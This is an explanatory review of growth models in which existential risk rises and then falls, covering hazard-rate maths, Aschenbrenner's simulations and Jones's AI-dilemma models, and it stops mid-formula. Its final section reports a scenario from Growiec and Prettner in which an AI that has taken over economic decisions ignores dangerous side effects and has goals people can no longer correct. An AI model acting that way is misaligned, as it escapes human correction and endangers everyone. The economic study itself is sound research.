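# Economic growth models in which existential risk rises and then falls

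## The economic ideas behind the models, up to 2019

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Technological progress can raise or lower the chance of one. It has produced nuclear weapons and may produce engineered viruses far worse than natural ones, but it has also produced vaccines and made people richer, so they can buy protection they could not afford before. Since 2019 a few economists have used models of economic growth to work out how these effects combine over time. They ask whether the yearly chance of catastrophe keeps rising as technology advances, or peaks and then falls because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, and if it does peak, when.

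Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built the first model in which existential risk rises and then falls, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt it under the same title. Much of the modelling framework came from earlier work by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, who has since studied the related question of how much risk from AI a society should accept in exchange for growth.

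### Hazard rates and long-run survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the area under the hazard rate curve over all future time. The survival probability is the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens, and it equals e to the power of minus cumulative risk.

Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year. Over 1,000 years the risk adds up to 1, and the chance of getting through is e^(−1), or about 37%. Over 10,000 years it is less than one in 20,000, and in the limit it is zero. Now suppose the hazard rate starts at the same 0.1% but shrinks by 1% a year. Cumulative risk is then 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 over the whole of the future, and humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving for ever. (For ever here means that humanity never destroys itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set aside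 natural dangers such as asteroids, citing an estimate that these carry a hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year.)

Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year and falls to a half of that after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. The chance of lasting a million years is still about 40%, but cumulative risk grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the rate instead falls with the square of those numbers, to a quarter after one century and a ninth after two, cumulative risk again totals 0.1 and the chance of surviving forever is again about 90%. This requirement is mathematical and holds under any economic theory, but economics is needed to explain why the hazard rate would fall that fast.

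### What a year of life is worth

The economists' explanation starts from the idea that an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to people as they get richer. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly that value falls. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next dollar if γ = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

For most purposes only these marginal values matter. Decisions about life and death are different, because a person who weighs a risk of dying needs to know how good being alive is in total, compared with being dead. Economists usually set the utility of death at zero and write the utility of a year lived at consumption c as

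u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where ū is a constant. When γ is above 1 the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so ū has to be positive for life to be worth living, and it is also a ceiling. No amount of consumption can make a year better than ū.

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones used this constant to examine whether the rise in US health spending, from 5.2% of resources in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, could be a sensible response to higher incomes. Many earlier papers had left the constant out, which limited them to values of γ below 1. Including it allowed a higher γ, which led the model to produce the rise in spending. A family that already has two cars gets little from a third, while an extra year of life gives it another year to enjoy everything it owns. Hall and Jones projected that the best share of resources to spend on health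 would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century.

The quantity behind this result is the relative value of life, meaning the worth of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. To get it, divide the utility of the year by the marginal utility of consumption, which turns it into units of consumption, and then divide by consumption itself. The result is

ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

If γ = 2 and ū = 5, the formula gives 5 − 1 = 4 at a consumption of 1, so a year of life is worth four years' consumption. At a consumption of 2 it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so a year of life is worth nine years' consumption, or 18 units, up from 4. The year's utility rises only from 4 to 4.5, but an extra unit of consumption now adds only a quarter as much utility as before.

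If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the ratio stays at 1/(1−γ) as people get richer. If γ equals 1, utility is logarithmic and the ratio rises slowly. If γ is above 1, the ratio rises without limit. Safety is then a luxury, in the sense that richer people will give up a larger fraction of their consumption for a given cut in the risk of death. This holds even if people care only about their own lives and not about future generations.

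### Pollution that rises and then falls

Health spending gives a reason for danger to fall as income grows, but not for it to rise first. The idea of an initial rise came from environmental economics. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, built a simple model in which pollution rises and then falls as income per person grows. Economists call this shape an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar path for income inequality.

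In Stokey's model, an imagined planner makes choices for society to maximise welfare. Technology sets the economy's maximum output, A. The planner picks how dirty production will be, on an index z from 0 to 1. Consumption is Az and pollution is Az^β, where β is greater than 1. If β is 3, giving up 1% of output cuts pollution by about 3%.

While the economy is poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner chooses the dirtiest technique available, z = 1, and pollution grows at the same rate as output. Once the economy is rich enough that this is no longer worthwhile, the planner sets z so that the benefit of 1% more consumption equals the harm from the 3% more pollution that comes with it.

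The condition on γ follows from that balance. The utility of 1% more consumption is proportional to c times c^(−γ), or c^(1−γ). If every unit of pollution does the same harm, the planner will keep pollution proportional to c^(1−γ) too, so the curve turns down only if γ is above 1. With γ = 2, for example, pollution halves each time consumption doubles. With γ = 1 it levels off, and with γ below 1 it keeps rising forever, but more slowly than before.

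Cutting pollution this way is also expensive. In this example, potential output has to quadruple for consumption to double while pollution halves, and society gives up a growing share of that output. Real pollution control has cost far less. In the United States it took roughly 1 or 2% of output over the decades in which emissions of most major air pollutants fell, so better clean-up technology probably achieved much of the reduction that the model attributes to forgone output. This doesn't refute Stokey's mechanism, but it means a curve of the right shape in the pollution data is weak evidence for it.

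Trammell and Aschenbrenner later adopted a function very similar to Stokey's, replacing pollution with the hazard rate. The change matters because pollution reduces welfare each year, whereas an existential catastrophe ends it altogether, and the size of that loss depends on how good life has become.

### Growth as Russian roulette

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) brought death directly into growth theory. Drafts had circulated since 2010, and the 2013 version began with what Jones called a "Russian roulette" model.

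Each generation consists of a single person who lives for one period and inherits enough knowledge to consume c. That person makes one decision, whether to do research. With a high probability, 1−π, research succeeds and consumption grows by a fixed percentage ḡ. With a small probability π it causes a disaster and the person dies. Without research, consumption stays where it is and nobody is in danger. For small steps, research is worth the gamble as long as

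ḡ > π/(1−π) × the relative value of life.

The growth rate and the chance of disaster are constant, so whether the inequality holds depends only on the last term. If γ is below 1, the relative value of life is constant, and a society that finds research worthwhile once will always find it worthwhile. If γ is above 1, the term keeps rising with consumption until the inequality fails, and research and growth then stop. The same happens with logarithmic utility.

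With γ = 2 and ū = 5 as before, if each success raises consumption by 2% and each round of research carries a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, people who start from a consumption of 1 do research for 72 rounds. They stop permanently once consumption passes about 4.1. Making research ten times safer raises this threshold to about 39 but doesn't remove it.

A disaster in the 2013 model kills only one generation, and the next is still born. In the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones spelled out the existential reading, in which the risk falls on everyone at once and there is no next generation. He also offered a more "mundane" reading, in which a new product kills a small share of the population, as asbestos and lead paint did. On the existential reading, a society with γ below 1 keeps growing until the catastrophe, which happens with probability one. A society with higher γ eventually stops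 taking the risk. In the example above, it has a 93% chance of surviving its 72 rounds, after which it is safe.

A society that stops developing new technology is safe in this model because, by assumption, all the danger comes from the act of development. Writers on the subject call this transition risk. State risk, by contrast, comes from having a technology and lasts as long as the technology exists. If the world stopped inventing but kept its nuclear arsenals, the danger of nuclear war would remain, and a constant yearly risk, however small, is eventually fatal.

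Jones noted that the roulette model also leaves out the lives that research saves. He built a larger model in which some scientists and workers raise consumption, while others produce life-saving goods, such as drugs, seatbelts and lifeguards. A person's mortality rate falls as spending on these goods rises, with an elasticity β, so that 1% more spending cuts mortality by β%. As mortality falls, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but as people get richer, each death prevented is worth more. The second effect is stronger if γ is above 1 + β. In that case, the share of scientists and workers who serve consumption shrinks towards zero, and consumption keeps growing but more slowly than it could, perhaps at 1% a year where 4% was feasible. If γ is below 1 + β, people and research shift towards consumption instead.

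Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calls the move towards life-saving work a "pivot to safety". Whether real societies make this pivot depends on two numbers, β and γ, that Jones had to take from data. American death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, while health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Even if health spending caused the whole decline, β is only about 0.29. With that value, γ must be above roughly 1.3 for the pivot to happen.

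The evidence on γ is less consistent. Research on asset prices and labour supply points to values above 1, often above 1.5. Most studies of how willingly people shift consumption between years agree, but Jones cites two that imply a γ below 1. Direct measurements of the value of life also conflict. A comparison of many studies found that it rises more slowly than income, which would undo the mechanism. Two studies that followed it over time found that it rises about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of about 2. The studies over time are better suited to a growth model, but there are only two of them.

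Jones also looked at trends in research. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007, and medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4% of US patents in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. These trends are in the direction Jones's theory predicts, but Jones was careful not to call them a test, since health care includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, and other forces could have driven the trends. The evidence is also less applicable to existential risk, because patients who pay for treatment benefit personally, while safety from a global catastrophe requires collective decisions. Jones set aside failures of collective decision-making and studied what a society would do if it allocated its resources as well as possible.

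None of these models produces a hazard rate that rises and then falls. In the roulette model, the hazard rate is constant until research stops, then drops to zero. In the two-sector model, mortality only falls, because consumption does no harm.

### The time of perils

The idea that existential risk rises and then falls had meanwhile become familiar outside economics. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils" and imagined that it might occur on many planets. Once they acquire the power to destroy themselves, some civilisations learn to limit how they use it and survive, while others die out. The philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar view of humanity in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous in human history, and that if people acted wisely they would survive and their descendants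 could spread beyond the Earth.

Both men described a dangerous period that humanity might not survive, and both thought prudence was the way through it. Neither tied the end of the danger to economic growth or said how fast the hazard rate would have to fall. The claim matters because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, people who believe that existential risk is high today can hope for a long future only if they also believe the danger is temporary. That makes the time of perils an attractive belief, which is a reason to ask for evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that its supporters mostly assert it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree.

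The economic work described so far could not settle the question either. Stokey, Jones and their colleagues had shown why a richer society would shift resources into safety, but none of them had worked out how a hazard rate would change over time, or when a society that chooses its safety spending well has any chance of surviving forever.

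## Aschenbrenner's first model, 2019–2020: a peak centuries away

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked out the missing path of the hazard rate during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supervised by Philip Trammell. He started from Jones's economy, in which people work on either consumption or safety, and made consumption a source of danger, much as output creates pollution in Stokey's model. His draft is dated 2 September 2019, and all the simulation results below come from it. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, published a later version in 2020. Its abstract still includes the claim that risk rises and then falls, but omits the earlier warning that catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

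### Two sectors and one hazard rate

Everyone in the model is either a scientist or a worker, and serves either consumption or safety. Scientists produce ideas, and workers use the ideas to produce goods. Safety goods include anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as better locks on nuclear weapons or better containment in laboratories. If C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods, the hazard rate is

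δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant. So 1% more consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and 1% more safety lowers it by about β%.

C and H are both totals for the whole world. Jones measured life-saving goods per person, which makes sense for seatbelts. But the risk of a nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads, and the risk of an engineered virus escaping depends on the total amount of hazardous biotechnology, regardless of population.

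Because the model uses totals, the size of the economy affects the hazard rate. If the economy doubles and people divide their work as before, consumption and safety both double, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, it rises by 7%. The difference ε − β is the scale effect, which Aschenbrenner also calls the fragility of the world. Earlier economic studies of catastrophes had implicitly set it to zero.

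Growth comes from research, which depends on population. In the long run, with a fixed division of labour, each 1% of population growth adds αλ/(1−φ)% to the growth of output per person. Here α is how much ideas raise output, λ is how much extra scientists add to research, and φ is how much existing ideas help people find new ones. The expression measures the strength of returns to research.

A planner then divides up the work. The planner stands for a typical person who lives forever, cares only about their own consumption and survival, and discounts the future at a rate ρ. Let X be the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the whole future, measured in years of consumption. It is the expected loss from one year's exposure to catastrophe. The planner's rule for workers is

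(workers in safety) / (workers in consumption) = βX / (1 − εX).

For example, if a year of life is worth four years' consumption and ρ is 2%, the whole future is worth roughly 4/0.02 = 200 years' consumption. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, X is 0.2, and the rule puts about 6% of workers in safety.

X can't rise above 1/ε. At that level, an extra 1% of consumption does as much harm through added risk as it does good, so the planner would not want more.

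### When the curve turns down

If ε is below β, growth makes the hazard rate fall exponentially even when the share of people working on safety stays fixed, so humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If ε equals β, a fixed share gives a constant hazard rate, which is eventually fatal.

If ε is above β, a fixed share is worse still, because the hazard rate grows without limit. The planner can prevent this by moving people into safety work, which eventually employs almost everyone. In the long run X settles at its ceiling of 1/ε, so the hazard rate has to fall as fast as the value of the future rises. If γ is above 1, that value keeps growing with consumption and the hazard rate falls exponentially to zero. If γ is below 1, the value of the future levels off relative to consumption, and the hazard rate levels off too. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate approaches zero, but too slowly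 for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

This works only if the scale effect is moderate. If (ε − β)/β is greater than αλ/(1−φ), the strength of returns to research, catastrophe is certain. Suppose ε is 0.5, β is 0.3, αλ/(1−φ) is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year. With consumption per person held constant, population growth raises the hazard rate by 0.2% a year, while better safety technology lowers it by only 0.15%, even with nearly everyone working in safety. Stopping population growth doesn't help, because safety technology also stops improving. Cutting consumption per person would help, but the cuts would have to continue until life was no longer worth living.

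Whether catastrophe is certain depends on how the model generates growth. Snodin (2020) reported in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critical review written in consultation with Trammell, that Trammell had tried a version with a fixed population and productivity that grows on its own. In that version, catastrophe was not inevitable, provided γ was not too small. The result was provisional because they knew of a few minor errors in Aschenbrenner's draft and were still checking it.

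### Evidence for the middle case

Aschenbrenner focused on the case where ε is moderately above β and γ is above 1. His evidence that ε exceeds β was a rough historical argument. World output grew many times over during the twentieth century, and the danger from technology arguably did too. People had spent almost nothing on preventing existential catastrophe a century or two earlier, so safety's share of output had probably risen. If the hazard rate rose anyway, ε must be greater than β.

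The inference is valid if the formula is right, but he had no data series for either the hazard rate or safety spending. Holness-Tofts, in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, judged that measuring the past size of the safety sector would be very hard, and measuring the past chance of human-caused catastrophe close to impossible. Snodin added that ε and β might change. For example, safety technologies could be weak today and strong later, and a forecast based on today's values would then be wrong even if those values were known perfectly.

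Little rules out the hopeless case either. Aschenbrenner assumed that the strength of returns to research was between 0.5 and 2, and thought the lower end might be more realistic because new ideas seem to be getting harder to find. At 0.5, the world is doomed if ε is 0.75 and β is anywhere below 0.5. He called this case "surprisingly possible". He set it aside partly because nothing anyone does could then change the long-run outcome, which is a reason to act as if the middle case is true but isn't evidence that it is.

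### The simulation

Aschenbrenner proved that the hazard rate eventually falls, but the rise before it comes from a simulation. He set γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, ρ = 2% and population growth at 1% a year, then searched for values of the other parameters that would produce a year resembling the present. In that year, a year of life would be worth about four years' consumption, consumption per person would be growing at about 1%, about 95% of workers would be producing consumption goods, and the hazard rate would be about 0.1%. He took the 0.1% benchmark from earlier work, including the Stern Review on climate change. He described the exercise as an illustration, not a formal calibration.

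The equations allowed two broad kinds of path, one where growth starts very fast and slows down, and one where it starts slow and speeds up. Aschenbrenner chose the second because it looks more like recorded history.

On that path the hazard rate is low at first and climbs as the economy expands. The planner starts moving workers into safety, and later scientists too, but for a long time the scale effect is stronger. The hazard rate eventually falls once safety grows fast enough relative to consumption. Consumption per person rises throughout because better technology more than offsets the falling share of people who produce consumption goods.

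Given survival to the present, the chance of surviving forever is 19.3%. This implies a cumulative risk of about 1.65, the same as 1,650 years at today's assumed rate would produce. As Aschenbrenner noted, the result depends heavily on that rate, because a different figure for today would rescale the whole curve.

It also depends on the returns to research. Aschenbrenner's final parameters put the strength of these returns at 1.8, close to the top of his range. His formulas then give a hazard rate that falls by 0.24% a year in the long run. If the strength were 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the rate would fall by less than 0.03% a year. Even if that decline had started today from a hazard rate of 0.1%, the chance of surviving forever would be below 3%. Other parameters do give a curve of the same general shape, as Aschenbrenner said, but they can give very different odds of survival.

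### When risk peaks

Aschenbrenner did not give a year for the peak. He wrote that the timescales appear to involve "hundreds or even thousands of years", and that a view of even a few hundred years around the present would probably show only rising risk. His chart covers the next 1,000 years and includes the downturn, so the peak in this simulation is probably several centuries away but less than a millennium. This makes the prediction very hard to test, because an observer who saw risk rise for the next 200 years could not tell from the trend whether it would ever fall.

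The peak is delayed mainly because growth is slow and rising wealth changes the planner's priorities slowly. With γ at 1.5 and a year of life worth four years' consumption today, doubling consumption raises that value to only about 6.5 years' consumption. At 1% growth a year, the doubling takes 70 years. For the value to rise tenfold, to 40, people would have to be 49 times richer, which would take nearly 400 years at that rate. Workers can change sectors instantly in the model, but the planner doesn't want most of them to until people are much richer. Safety technology also builds up slowly, because the planner moves scientists later than workers.

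So the long wait results from the chosen numbers. In the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), riceissa asked why the charts covered centuries when people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years. Holness-Tofts answered that other parameters, such as a higher growth rate, could shorten the curve to decades. He also conceded that if AI led to a decisive outcome within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth would never arrive.

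The assumption of steady population growth also looks odd over such a long period. At 1% a year, population grows more than 20,000-fold in 1,000 years. Snodin agreed that this clearly contradicts population forecasts, but thought it mattered little as long as something else kept the economy growing at a roughly constant rate.

### Faster growth and more patience

Aschenbrenner next asked whether faster growth would help. He doubled population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years around the present, which leaves the population about 35% larger from then on. The hazard rate then stays higher than it would have been for a long time, possibly for centuries. But people become richer sooner, so the planner moves resources into safety sooner and the hazard rate starts to fall earlier. The chance of surviving forever rises from 19.3% to 20.8%.

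A temporary boom has the opposite effect. When Aschenbrenner set population growth at 2% for 40 years and then at zero for the next 40, the economy returned to its original path. The boom added risk while it lasted but made nobody permanently richer, and the probability of long-run survival fell by 0.17 percentage points. This result calls for some caution because it is small and he had to match the two simulated paths by an approximate method, which he called imperfect.

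The first result got most of the attention. Aschenbrenner argued in a popular essay that stagnation is the dangerous choice and growth leads to safety. He introduced the essay on his website under the title *The Risks of Stagnation*, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it in October 2020 under the headline *Stagnation is the real risk*.

Patience, like growth, makes the planner care more about safety. When a year of life is already worth many years' consumption, the value of the future is roughly the value of a year of life divided by ρ, so halving ρ doubles it. Doubling consumption multiplies it by 2^(γ−1). If γ is 2, the two changes have the same effect. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption has the same effect as cutting ρ from 2% to 1.41%, and if γ is 1.1, the same effect as cutting it to 1.87%. (These figures understate the effect of growth when people are poorer.) Snodin thought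 that persuading people to discount the future less was probably easier than raising the growth rate, depending on γ. The comparison leaves out the cost of each change, so the model can't show which is the better investment.

### One planner and many rivals

In a comment on Snodin's review, the existential risk researcher Carl Shulman objected to the model's use of a planner. He wrote that treating policy as one collective choice between consumption and danger meant "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that a world that chose this way would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. In reality, even the largest country has only a small share of the people whom a catastrophe would harm, and politicians care much more about their own careers than about how their country fares. Countries also build dangerous weapons because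 they fear conquest, and that fear doesn't go away when they get richer.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this, acknowledging in the draft that safety is a global public good and that the world is unlikely to provide enough of it. He gave two reasons for studying the optimum anyway. First, institutions will probably aim at it over centuries, so it may be a rough guide to what they do. Second, it shows the most safety that an impatient public would accept, since even perfect institutions would be limited by how much people care about the future. He called this limit the "democratic possibilities frontier".

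The second reason is better, but it makes the 19.3% a best case. That figure is the chance with perfect coordination under these assumptions, and the real chance would be lower. The second reason also weakens the argument for faster growth, which works only if a richer world moves resources into safety. If the safety share stays fixed while ε is above β, the model's hazard rate rises without limit, and faster growth makes it rise sooner.

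In the exchange that followed, one person replied that impatience mattered more than poor coordination. If the United States valued foreigners' lives as highly as its own citizens', it might pay about ten times as much for safety, but if it stopped discounting the future, it might pay many orders of magnitude more. The response was that patience also raises the stakes of rivalry. For example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preemptive war because they feared long-run totalitarianism.

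Snodin suggested that the model could represent military competition with a higher ε, since richer states can afford more dangerous weapons. The equations would stay the same, but a higher ε also moves the world closer to the case in which catastrophe is certain. Holness-Tofts listed a version of the model without central coordination as one of the most promising extensions.

### Whether the climb is worth it

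Another objection accepts that risk rises and then falls with growth, but questions whether growth should continue. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's essay under the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter supposed that risk is still low today but would be very high at its peak, perhaps because of advanced AI. In that case, stagnation might be better than growing through the peak.

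In the model, stagnation keeps the hazard rate constant, so humanity has no chance of surviving forever, and any growth that leads past the peak to safety is an improvement. But people may also care how long humanity lasts if it doesn't last forever. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the expected time until a catastrophe is 1,000 years. If getting past the peak meant a billion more years, growth would give a longer expected future unless the chance of getting past it was below about one in a million. At a constant rate of one in a million a year, the threshold would be one in 1,000. Benjamin Todd raised the question of expected lives in the 2019 forum discussion, and Aschenbrenner replied that a very long future would be worth far more than anything possible in a world that is bound to end in catastrophe.

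The case against stagnation also assumes that the danger is state risk, which persists when growth stops. Riceissa expected the hazard rate to drop if people stopped inventing dangerous technologies, and suspected that faster growth would produce the same total risk in less time. If most of the danger is transition risk, Riceissa is right, and the gain from 19.3% to 20.8% disappears. Trammell agreed that the model leaves out experiments that might go wrong, but guessed that most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. He thought that if the current rate were 1% a century, a halt to growth might lower it to 0.8%.

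## Jones on AI, 2023–2025: when to stop, not when risk peaks

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that advanced AI is dangerous only while people use it, so a society can decide how much risk to run by deciding when to stop. The hazard rate is constant while the AI runs and zero after the planner switches it off. Because the rate doesn't rise and then fall, the only date in the model is the stopping time.

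### How long to run the AI

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and everyone faces a yearly chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) · u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

Running the AI for slightly longer raises consumption at the rate g, but risks lives at the rate δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two balance:

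relative value of life = g/δ.

This is almost the same rule as in Jones's Russian roulette model, and here too growth stops once people are rich enough.

For AI, Jones assumed growth of 10% a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years, and a risk of 1% a year. He called his risk figures "completely made up", but he took the relative value of life from data. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, a ratio of about 6. The planner therefore runs the AI until the ratio rises from 6 to 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

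With logarithmic utility this takes a long time, because the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption. The stopping time is

T = 1/δ − 6/g = 100 − 60 = 40 years.

By then people are 55 times richer, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. The ratio reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

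The answer is just as sensitive to the illustrative annual risk. If that risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Total risk depends only on g/δ, so if growth and annual risk both doubled, the planner would run the AI for half as long and accept the same total risk.

The "40 years", T, is also better read as an amount of AI use than as a date. To keep the model simple, Jones made all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever, so the discount rate has no effect on T. Without AI, the model's economy doesn't grow.

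Tom Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a forum post that extends the paper, drops both simplifications. Risk and growth arrive over time, and the economy grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and Jones's other numbers, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 and the discount rates that governments commonly use, the planner never starts the AI. The AI adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that would have grown richer anyway. If AI growth is much faster than 10%, ordinary growth makes less difference.

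### The highest risk worth taking

Jones's second model does include discounting and ordinary growth. The planner adopts AI permanently or not at all, and adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculated the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner counts the welfare of everyone alive and discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. Deaths raise the effective rate to 2%.

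The cutoffs in the 2023 working paper are:

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is worth little. With γ at 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7. Jumping to the ceiling would justify a one in seven extinction risk if the alternative were stagnation. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, in discounted terms, so the cutoff is one in fourteen, or 7.1%. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones found unappealing.

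Unlike extra consumption, an extra year of life adds a full year's utility however rich people already are. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted value of the future by a third. That alone justifies an existential risk of up to 25%, and the gain in consumption accounts for the few remaining percentage points.

This result depends on how the planner counts people. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster permanently. If the planner discounts the future much less, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without a mortality gain, but rises from 30% to 91% with one. Jones checked this with a simpler example in which the number of births is fixed, nobody discounts the future and AI doubles the length of life, which gives a cutoff of 50%. The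 planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower all the cutoffs. Mortality without AI also stays at 1% forever in the model, so every future advance in medicine counts as a benefit of AI.

A revised version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones summarised its results in October 2025 slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* as a 33% risk with logarithmic utility, 2% or less with γ at 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI halves mortality. These figures differ slightly from the 2023 table but show the same pattern.

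### Waiting for safer AI

Both models take the danger as given. Jones noted that it might be better to delay AI while safety research makes it less dangerous, and Houlden worked out some cases. He assumed that AI brings 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause reduces the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth exceeds the gain from extra safety. In the best case, the pause adds 3.27% to the value of the future.

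Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only when the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly searched for the best pause only locally. Such a search can miss a long pause that is better than none if a short pause is worse than none. With the corrected code, pausing was worthwhile in more cases.

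### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI is coming and asked what share of GDP should go towards making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compared this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response.

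How much of this is worth spending depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, at the end of ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones called the ten years a "time of perils", but their length is an input, and the model includes no mechanism that ends the danger. The planner places no value on future generations.

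In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years before the danger arrives, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 12.5% if it would remove four fifths. Weak measures reduce risk too little for the money, while very strong ones achieve most of the possible reduction with less spending. If the danger arrives after five years, the best share is 16.9%. If it arrives after twenty, the share is 10.2%, because the spending has longer to add up. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

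Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high on the draft's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because the formula includes the effects of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years' cost reduces the baseline answer to zero, and with everything else unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. That doesn't defeat the general argument. In a survey of AI researchers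 that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation still gives about 8% of GDP a year. In his October slides, Jones suggested that a much smaller sum would be easy to justify, $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP.

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) agreed that society should invest heavily but doubted that it would. She used asteroid defence as a test case. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion to halve its risk of devastation by an asteroid, a cut of about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would use. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

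The estimate depends on a guess about how far the risk has fallen, and Chevalier noted that other assumptions would raise the implied value, though a tenfold gap is hard to explain entirely this way. She suggested that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may not think of extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since an asteroid defence protects everyone. With AI, there is also the problem that if one country holds back development, others may take more risks to get ahead. Chevalier's evidence is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's model, where the hazard rate falls only because society spends what the planner would.

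### A hazard rate that never falls

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Growiec and Prettner considered what happens after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In one of their scenarios, growth has dangerous side effects that the AI ignores because its goals became fixed before anyone knew about those effects. They started from Aschenbrenner's hazard formula and removed safety spending. They expect that an AI whose goals people could still correct would spend on safety and produce an existential risk Kuznets curve, but they did not model that path.

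For their calculations they replaced his formula with two milder ones:

δ = ε log C

and

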